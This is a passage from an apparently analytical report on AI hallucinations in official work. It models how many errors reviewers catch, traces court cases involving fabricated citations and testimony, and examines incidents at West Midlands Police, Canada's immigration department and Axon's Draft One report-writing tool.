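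Software can also check the output before a person does. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. With so many false alarms, a clerk might start to ignore the warnings. Newer models may do better, but a court should ask vendors what share of errors their software finds and what share of its warnings are correct.

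### How many errors remain

The number of faulty documents left after review is

documents × share that are faulty × (1 − share of faulty ones caught)

Suppose an office produces 10,000 interview summaries and 9% are faulty, which is the share that specialists removed in the Home Office pilot. If caseworkers catch and correct 80% of the 900 faulty summaries, 180 remain. The table shows how the number remaining changes with the catch rate.

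| Catch rate | Faulty summaries caught | Faulty summaries remaining | Share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 80% | 720 | 180 | 1.8% |
| 65% | 585 | 315 | 3.2% |
| 35% | 315 | 585 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 8.1% |

Each percentage point in the catch rate corresponds to nine summaries. For comparison, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 65% of the time overall, and 35% when a source seemed to support the advice. Nobody knows whether caseworkers would do better or worse.

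A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors reviewers miss. Suppose 600 of the 900 faulty summaries contain a false statement and 300 leave out something important, and reviewers catch 90% of the false statements but only 30% of the omissions. They catch 70% of the errors overall but miss 60 false statements and 210 omissions, so more than three-quarters of the errors they miss are omissions.

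The 180 errors that the first reviewer missed are likely to be the plausible ones, so a second reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them. If the second reviewer catches 40%, 108 errors remain. Only 36 would remain if the second reviewer also caught 80%, independently of the first.

Better models do not guarantee that fewer errors get past reviewers either. If the share of faulty summaries halves to 4.5%, but reviewers relax and catch 60% of them instead of 80%, the office still misses 180 faulty summaries. This is plausible because people who rarely find an error have less reason to keep looking.

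The share of notes that contain errors before staff check them is also uncertain. *One note in three* found that between 28% and 97% of sampled medical notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. If staff caught 80% of the faulty notes, they would still miss between 560 and 1,940 in every 10,000 notes checked. An office therefore has to decide which errors matter before it can say how well its staff catch them.

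### How far the laboratory resembles daily work

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of doctors and language models use short written cases. In a clinic, a doctor can catch a mistake by asking the patient another question, ordering a test or waiting to see whether the symptoms change. Participants also know that their errors will not harm a patient, so they may take less care than they would at work.

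Other differences suggest that reviewers perform worse in daily work. In both trials that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, half of the cases contained one, so an attentive doctor had several chances to become suspicious. A caseworker might read ten good summaries for every faulty one. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other patients waiting. Experiments also usually last one session, while habits of trust may develop over months. Sánchez considers the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance too limited to establish how large or lasting the effect is. The experiments show that trained professionals can miss serious errors, but not how often they will do so in a particular office.

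### Whether review works or moves the blame

Some of the evidence supports human review. Doctors in several of these studies did better with imperfect AI than without it, and the traffic lights improved their scores further. Checking also removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in routine care, with about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, with no loss of specificity. But the radiologists were looking at the mammogram itself, whereas a caseworker with a summary may never open the transcript.

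Critics reply that most offices have reviewers sign off without giving them the conditions they need to catch errors. Medical Economics (2026) describes a trade in which the AI scribe takes over the typing and the doctor takes on the harder job of finding a rare, serious error among notes that all look fine. Australia's national health safety commission has warned clinicians that they are "susceptible to automation bias" when they use scribes. Topaz and colleagues add that liability for a scribe's errors is unsettled and that doctors may hesitate to use one if they could be held responsible. On this view, review protects the vendor and the institution more than the patient, because there is always a named person who should have caught the error.

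The critics are right that review is unreliable when staff are only told to check. A caseworker with no link to the transcript and no extra time cannot reliably find a plausible false sentence, however conscientious they are. The Home Office's summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, so additional checking that took longer than that would cancel the benefit. Across 10,000 cases, each extra minute of checking per case adds about 167 hours of staff time.

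An office that believes its reviewers can catch errors could test this by planting known errors in a sample of summaries, counting how many its staff report, and withdrawing the altered summaries before anyone decides a claim. If staff caught 35% of the errors, the office would know that its procedure was at fault, and it would be hard to justify disciplining a caseworker who missed the next one.

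## Fabricated law and evidence in court records

Court filings are checked more than most official documents. The lawyer who signs a filing is supposed to check it, the opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, and the judge has to explain the ruling. When one of them finds an invented case, the judge often describes the error in a public decision. These decisions provide an unusually detailed record of hallucinations in official use, but they cover only the ones that were caught.

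### The register of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a worldwide register of these decisions. He started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in law (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes a decision if the judges did more than mention AI briefly and found, explicitly or implicitly, that someone in the case had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, but the collection includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. Many courts only gave a warning, so an entry does not mean that the court punished anyone, or that it knew which tool had produced the error.

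The register has grown more than elevenfold since NPR (2025) reported on it in July 2025.

| Date | Decisions on the register |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 |
| December 2025 | about 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| June 2026 | about 1,600 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries in October 2026. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is easier to obtain there, so the figure does not show that Americans make more of these errors. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). About 20 involved others, including experts, prosecutors and judges. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 for 2024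 to 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Matthew Lee's separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026, shows a similar pattern. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of the entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for the largest share, 24%. Lee warns that these figures do not show whether lawyers or people without lawyers make more errors, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

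Charlotin also records the type of error. Of the 50 most recent decisions in his list from late January 2026, 47 involved at least one invented court case. Seventeen involved misrepresented material, ten false quotations and two outdated law. Some decisions fell into several of these groups.

The register's mix of errors is very different from what Magesh and colleagues found when they tested legal research products, whose errors were mostly misrepresentations of real cases. This may be partly because many litigants use general chatbots instead. Misrepresentations are also harder to catch than fabrications, so the register probably undercounts them more.

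### Why the register cannot give an error rate

A hallucination reaches the register only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Parties may settle before a judge rules, and a judge may ignore an untraceable citation without mentioning it. Many lower court decisions are never published, which is why Lee told the *Guardian* that the British cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

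One entry from January 2026 shows that finding hallucinations can depend on who checks for them. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented man without establishing whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own automated checker, which found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

More people now look for these errors than in 2023, so some of the register's growth reflects better detection. Lawyers have learned to look up citations they don't recognize, and readers send Charlotin decisions he has missed. The register could therefore grow faster even if the number of faulty filings stayed the same.

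The latest figures suggest the number of cases is now falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from earlier years. In late January the register held only 912 decisions, at least 50 of them from 2026. At most 862 were from earlier years, so he has added at least 82 older decisions since then, an increase of about a tenth. If the third-quarter figure also grows by a tenth, it will reach about 414, still below the first two quarters. The decline therefore looks real but smaller than it first appears. It also fits a shift towards subtler errors that fewer people catch.

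Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". In 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were many more than he had found. Both views can be true, because courts handle so many filings that even several times the known number could be a small share of the total. Even so, a faulty filing can harm a person whose liberty depends on it.

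It can also be hard to show that AI caused an error. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved.

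The court removed the two citations and the arguments based on them from the brief, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. The lawyer may be disciplined later, but her client lost part of his argument immediately.

### From an airline claim to a murder appeal

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous in June 2023. Two New York lawyers had filed a brief containing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In an earlier case, in May 2023, an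 Australian court dismissed a criminal appeal by a self-represented man who had cited non-existent authorities, perhaps with ChatGPT's help.

Contracts and personal injury are still the most common subjects among the American entries involving lawyers. Criminal cases raise different concerns because the client may spend years in prison.

In *State v. Sandoval*, a man convicted of killing his wife appealed to the Supreme Court of New Mexico. His lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare the main brief and filed it without checking the facts or the law. The brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including a supposed police officer named Michelle Amarillo. It also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes the court's order.

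Some of the invented evidence in the defence brief was very damaging to the defendant. The brief described a real witness testifying that the defendant had threatened him, but the witness had never said this.

This was a failure to summarise a source correctly, like the merging of the two brothers in the asylum example. The lawyer told the justices he had expected ChatGPT to produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". Software that searches a legal database for each citation would have caught none of the false testimony, so someone had to compare the brief with the trial record.

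The court held him in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 to a client protection fund, and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary proceedings end. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the justices also found he had shown "a lack of concern for his client". He had not told the client about the errors or the contempt proceedings.

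The order does not identify who first noticed the false testimony. The error did not change the result of the appeal, because the court threw out all the briefs, appointed the public defender and ordered the parties to start again. The client can still appeal but has to wait longer, and the public pays for his new lawyer. The error would have been much harder to correct if the justices had relied on the false testimony in a judgment.

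Specialist software does not remove the risk in criminal cases either. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the company that owns Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

Errors can also enter witness statements before they reach a lawyer. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. Asking a model to make a statement as moving as possible makes it more likely to add things the speaker never said.

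The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, but it rejected the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence. The police removed the officer from frontline duty. By contrast, an Arizona appeals court vacated a manslaughter sentence, though not the conviction, because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video of the dead victim that the appeals court considered unreliable.

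### Invented authorities in prosecutors' papers

In 2026 it emerged that lawyers for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had relied on fictitious cases in two High Court matters. The High Court's judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026) concerned two people fighting extradition to serve short prison sentences. One had sold fireworks without a licence, and the other had convictions for smuggling cigarettes and using a false identity document, among other offences.

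The dispute centred on *Pilecki v Poland*, a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Extradition required a sentence of at least four months, and *Pilecki* allowed judges to look at the total sentence for several offences instead of the sentence for each one. In June 2025 a CPS lawyer cited two later cases, neither of which existed, as proof that courts still applied this approach.

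The CPS lawyer who reviewed the document did not catch the false citations, and nine days later a barrister working for the prosecution repeated them in a second document. A High Court judge then gave the two Romanians permission to appeal, with the fictitious cases still in the papers. Nobody raised the problem until shortly before the hearing in February 2026, when the barrister could not find the cases and told the CPS. The Romanians' lawyers then discovered the problem independently.

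The CPS wrongly told the court that its own barrister had not noticed the error, and the judge repeated this in a draft judgment. The CPS corrected its statement in June and apologised again.

Mr Justice Sweeting found that the fake cases had no effect on the outcome, because they came to light before the hearing. He held that *Pilecki* still applied and dismissed both appeals. He accepted the CPS's apology and imposed no penalty, but described the episode in his judgment because such an error could have had serious consequences in other circumstances.

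The CPS had accepted that AI was the likely source but blamed the failure to check. It reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar problems, and reminded staff of their duties. In a letter of 3 March 2026 it assured the court that the risk of another incident was low.

Seven weeks later, another prosecutor relied on a precedent that did not exist. The defendant was a boy accused of committing rape when he was 11. His solicitors had asked the CPS to reconsider its decision to charge him. On 21 April a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case, and her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

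The boy's lawyers received the written reasons only on 7 October, 13 days before the High Court hearing, and found that *R v J* did not exist. In a witness statement, the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she relied on did not appear in that case.

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes the judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. The two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", but their "firm answer" was that it did not affect the result.

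For the judges, the important question was whether the principles in the prosecutor's reasons were wrong in law, whatever source she gave for them. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge and allowed the prosecution to continue.

This is a defensible way to decide a legal challenge. If a prosecutor states the law correctly, cancelling her decision because of a bad citation might only lead the CPS to make the same decision again. But it depends on judges being able to work out the correct law themselves. It would offer less protection against an invented fact, such as the threats in the New Mexico brief, because a judge cannot find out what a witness said by reading other judgments.

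The judgment in *LYC* contains no finding that AI produced *R v J*, and according to Bot Mutiny it does not mention AI. The *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search, but the CPS confirmed only that the error came from online legal research. Read strictly, Charlotin's rule would exclude the decision from his register. Lee's collection includes it because he also counts false citations of uncertain origin.

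Rose reports that the judges did not indicate any action against the prosecutor. The boy's lawyers exposed the error, and they had less than two weeks to do it. Brian Flanagan, who studies judges' use of AI at Maynooth University, told the *Guardian* that such a failure "takes on a different aspect" when the professional works for the state.

American prosecutors have faced similar complaints. In *Kjoller*, a California case, a judge had ordered a man to stay in jail until his trial on gun charges, and he challenged his detention. His lawyers found errors in the prosecution's papers that they thought were typical of AI. Charlotin's January list records one invented case, one misrepresented case and one misrepresented legal rule. It also records an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not act against them, but no penalty at that stage. The district attorney's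 office admitted that a prosecutor had used AI in a filing in a different case, but denied that AI caused the errors in this one. The order to show cause does not establish that the errors kept the man in jail.

### When the error is in the judge's order

A judge can reject a false citation from a lawyer, but a false citation in a court order becomes part of the reasons for a decision that the parties must obey. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders containing such errors.

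In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company then wrote to him that the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited and misstated the results of other cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and had to rule again on the company's request. He later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission.

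In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that did not appear in the law. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it, and he replaced it with a corrected version that still blocked the law. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks were complete.

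The correction did not change the immediate result in Mississippi, and neither judge paid a fine. The burden fell mainly on the parties, whose lawyers had to find the mistakes and persuade a judge to reconsider his own order, which is awkward for lawyers who will have to appear before him again.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, an appeal court overturned a trial court's order because it relied on two fictitious cases. The wife had asked the trial court to reopen the divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings, and the order refused her request. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common practice in some American courts.

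The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal. In his reply, the husband's lawyer defended the order with 15 further citations, and the Georgia Court of Appeals found that 11 were bogus. One of them supported a demand that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. In June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the trial court's order, sent the case back for a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer.

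If the wife had not appealed, the order would have stood. The trial judge, the only neutral person in a position to check the draft, signed it. That put a lawyer's invented case into a court order, where another lawyer or an AI system might later treat it as genuine.

Appeal courts disagree on what should happen when a judge relies on fictitious law but reaches a legally sound result. In a property dispute in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a junior judge cited four judgments that did not exist. The state's High Court accepted that the judge had acted in good faith and upheld the order because it considered the reasoning correct. In February 2026 the Supreme Court of India took a stricter view, declaring that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not just a mistake in decision-making.

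The High Court's approach resembles that of the English judges in *LYC* and avoids repeating a hearing that would end the same way. But a party has a right to know why they lost, and they cannot learn this from reasons based on fictitious cases. A higher court can remedy this by giving new reasons, but a party who cannot afford to appeal is left with the original order.

### What courts make lawyers pay

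Most entries on the register do not lead to heavy penalties. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 record a professional sanction and 158 list a sum of money, which can include the other side's legal fees. The median sum is $3,000. The largest, $110,204, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. In what the judge called a coverup, lawyers there deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the legal claims that those cases had supported.

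Courts often treat dishonesty about a mistake as worse than the mistake itself. A Colorado lawyer discovered false citations before a hearing, did not tell the court, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

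This gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes quickly, which also limits the damage to clients. It does less to encourage checking in advance. A lawyer who expects to have to do no more than apologize may decide that the time saved by not checking is worth the risk, especially if most errors go unnoticed.

English judges have threatened much harsher penalties. In *Ayinde*, a man who needed housing challenged the London borough of Haringey, and his barrister cited cases that did not exist. *Judgment Daze* (Gould, 2025) quotes the first judge's view that one of the arguments "had substance to it", though the authority for it was fake. The council had already provided accommodation by then, so the man did not lose his home because of the error. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

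The High Court then considered the case together with an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. In that claim, according to New Law Journal, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, which contained 18 fake cases. The court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who misuse AI could face public criticism, contempt proceedings or referral to the police.

A financial penalty on a law centre, such as the payment in *Ayinde*, can reduce the free help available to its other clients, who cannot pay for a lawyer. Poor clients need accurate filings as much as rich ones do, so this does not make the penalty wrong, but it is a reason to prefer training and supervision where a small organisation has made an honest mistake.

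Penalties that remove arguments from a brief also punish the client. The New Mexico court avoided this by replacing the lawyer and allowing new briefs. In Nebraska, the defendant lost the arguments that his lawyer had supported with fictitious cases, although some of those arguments might have been sound. If a person's liberty is at stake, allowing a corrected brief seems fairer than deciding the appeal without the argument.

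### People who cannot afford a lawyer

The case for leniency is stronger when someone has no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that people who represent themselves often use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. They may have no legal training or access to a commercial database. A tenant facing eviction might reasonably believe that a confident answer with a case name and date came from a real judgment.

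Courts already generally treat people who represent themselves more gently. Such litigants were involved in 28 of the 50 decisions in Charlotin's January list. Sixteen received only a warning, and three had to pay a fine or costs. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeal court found that nearly all the cases in a litigant's supplemental brief appeared fictitious, but it still considered the merits of the appeal.

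A few litigants faced much worse. *Peters v. Banner Health*, a Texas case with one invented authority and one false quotation, led to a recommendation to dismiss the claim "with prejudice", which would prevent the claimant from bringing it again. A $3,000 penalty, the median for American lawyers, could exceed the value of a claim for unpaid wages. If people expect penalties on this scale, some will abandon claims they would have won.

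The argument for penalties rests on the harm to opposing parties, who also have limited time and money. An invented case takes seconds to generate and can take an opponent much longer to rule out. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who warned that fake cases waste the money of the opposing party and the court. A *Guardian* report, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), adds that barristers now spend extra time checking whether authorities in case papers are real. In a family case, for example, the person who has to answer ten fictitious authorities may be a parent who has no lawyer either.

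Self-represented people are also less able to catch fabrications by others. The boy in *LYC* and the two Romanians had lawyers who knew where to look for a judgment and what its absence meant. Without a lawyer, a person who saw *R v J* cited in an official document would probably assume the case was real. A policy that was strict on litigants' errors but mild on those of prosecutors and judges would put the heaviest burden on the people least able to check for fabrications.

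A reasonable approach is for the court to ignore the fictitious authority, consider the argument itself, and explain what the person did wrong. The court can limit costs orders and fines to people who repeat the error after a warning or lie about it. This protects opponents from persistent misuse without closing the court to someone who made one honest mistake. Lawyers deserve less leniency, because clients pay them for this knowledge and courts rely on their signatures.

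Some courts prefer to make everyone confirm that their citations are real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a state court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Someone without a lawyer can manage to check that a judgment exists, since free databases contain many judgments and Hicks describes free tools for checking citations against court records. Checking that it is accurately cited requires understanding the judgment, which can be difficult even for a lawyer.

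Courts could automatically check whether every cited case exists when a document arrives, which is much easier than judging whether the case supports the argument. A clerk could then ask the filer to correct a citation before the opponent spent any money on it. A check that also covered prosecutors' papers and the court's own draft orders could have flagged the two fake cases in *Tobosaru* in June 2025, eight months before anyone raised them. It would not have caught the threats in the New Mexico brief, because only the trial record could show that the witness never described them.

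## Incidents in policing, immigration and health care

Judges publish their decisions, so an invented case in a court filing often leaves a public trace. Police forces, immigration offices and clinics keep most of their files private, and outsiders usually learn of a hallucination only when a journalist, an inspector or the person affected notices something odd. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the error affected the decision, since officials often have several reasons for a decision and might have reached the same one without the false information.

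### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no official visiting supporters. Three weeks earlier the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and others advise on safety at sports grounds, had decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban.

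On 24 October, eight days after that decision, the police gave the group a written report on the risks. In it, they stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Someone in the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reconstructed the order of events for the Home Secretary. Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office inspects police forces in England and Wales.

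| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | A West Midlands officer talks by video to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally |
| 10 October | A commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Police brief the group orally again, and it decides on the ban |
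| 24 October | Police give the group the written report containing the invented match |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi Tel Aviv |

On 16 October, the group could not have relied on the invented match, because the police did not mention it in either oral briefing. Cooke found the first briefing accurate in substance, apart from one detail about burning flags. In the second, officers did not repeat the letter's false claims.

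The written report could still have helped to keep the ban in place. The group met again on 24 October after heavy public criticism, and its chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, makes a stronger claim, that the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC, 2026). This fits the second decision but not the first. Even the second may have made little practical difference, because Maccabi had announced on 20 October that it would decline any tickets for its fans.

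Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in the report and attributes only the invented match to Copilot. Most of the others exaggerate or garble what Dutch police and official Dutch reports had described. The force wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris. The force also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". According to the Dutch police, one person, a Maccabi supporter, went into a canal, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

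The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), based on an inquiry by members of Parliament, indicates that AI did more than add one false sentence about the match to an already unreliable report. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It also traces to an AI search some of the information in the letter of 10 October, which the police sent six days before the ban.

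The letter portrayed the disorder as organised and aimed at Muslims, described people being thrown into the river, and put the number of Dutch police at 2,000. The committee does not identify which of these claims came from AI. The figure of 2,000 may have come from the Dutch commanders instead, since the force's records attribute it to them. Nobody can check those records against the call with the commanders, because it was not recorded and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

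The claims about Amsterdam matter more than the invented match because the force's assessment of the disorder there was the "tipping point" in its decision to recommend a ban. Cooke thought the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made the recommendation, even though officers did not repeat them to the group. This is plausible for the claims a commander had already put in a letter, but less certain for the West Ham match, which neither Cooke nor the committee places in any document before the written report.

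The force also had reasons that did not depend on Copilot. It had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Dutch police had said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they later explained that they were referring to disorder on both sides. On 8 October, two days before the letter, the commander had asked the advisory group to review whether away fans should attend.

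Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In their account, the AI claims strengthened a recommendation the force was already moving towards. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it does not establish whether the group would have banned the fans without the AI claims.

Anyone who checked a fixture list would have quickly found that the match was invented. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for checking such material, but some of the report's contents did not go through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report.

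### What the force told Parliament

The force then gave Parliament two wrong explanations. On 1 December 2025 its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and the information came from a Google search. Six days later he admitted in a letter to the committee that the source was Copilot.

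Evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee had asked him about AI directly in December. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Guildford left the force that month and received £57,800 (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*, 2026). Icke reports in *'Political pressure' may have led to ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that the force has blocked all access to Copilot.

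In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It saw an indication that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that misconduct notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

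The hallucination had a clearer effect on the force than on the fans. Without the invented match, Guildford would not have had to correct a false account of where it came from. The hallucination does not fully explain his departure, though, because he also left amid criticism of the ban and of the force's failure to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending it.

### A refusal that described someone else's job

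In February 2026 the Canadian immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was working as a researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. According to the refusal letter, her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The letter described a job that involved wiring control circuits, building robot panels, programming and troubleshooting, none of which Adé had ever done or claimed to have done.

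*When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a column by a Canadian lawyer, retells the case from a report in the *Toronto Star*. The letter said that IRCC had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. It was apparently the first refusal letter to disclose such use. Adé's lawyer asked how anyone could have read the description and believed it matched his client. He requested reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file.

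The department's public position is hard to reconcile with the letter. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a note IRCC prepared for the minister that month, states that the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". It also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's current uses. IRCC may not count a summary as support for a decision, but that distinction would give applicants little protection. In the asylum example, the summary contained no recommendation and still led to the refusal.

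Most commentary treats Adé's letter as a hallucination, but the published facts also fit a mix-up of files. A language model may have invented the duties, or it may have correctly summarised a document from another applicant, such as an electrician, that an officer or software gave it. It could also have drawn on a standard description of the wrong occupation. The duties fit together and sound like a real job, but this is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because a model can invent a coherent job as easily as it can copy one.

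Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, the duties are a hallucination if the model received Adé's file, because they contradict it. If the model received the electrician's file instead, the description may be faithful to its source, and the error happened before the model generated any text. This would also offer an answer to the lawyer's question, because an officer who checked the duties against the electrician's papers would have found that they matched.

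IRCC could probably determine which explanation is correct if it kept the model's input and output. It could also search other applications for the same phrases. If it found them, that would mean it had also sent part of one applicant's file to another. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a better model might invent fewer duties but would not stop someone from attaching the wrong document.

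The effect on Adé was the same either way, and the link to the decision is much stronger than in Birmingham. The false duties were the stated reason for refusing her. This does not fully prove that they caused the refusal, since an officer can decide on other grounds and then use a tool to draft the reasons. Reopening a file also does not mean that the applicant qualifies. But when an office gives one reason and that reason is false, it seems fair to expect the office to show that it had another.

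Adé could challenge the refusal because the letter quoted the false duties, whereas the man in the asylum example received only a conclusion about his credibility. Her case was also easier because the error was so large. If the letter had said that she assisted with research when she had led it, she might have thought an officer had simply read her references harshly.

### Police reports without a first draft

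Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that turns the cameras' audio into a written report. Hundreds of American departments use it. Canada's national police are testing it in Alberta and British Columbia on cases ranging from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not on major crimes such as murder, according to rdnewsnow's *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026).

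The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using public records and the company's manuals. The program transcribes body-camera audio, and a variant of ChatGPT writes a narrative from the transcript alone, without processing the video. The narrative contains bracketed gaps that the officer can fill in or delete. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies it into the police report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

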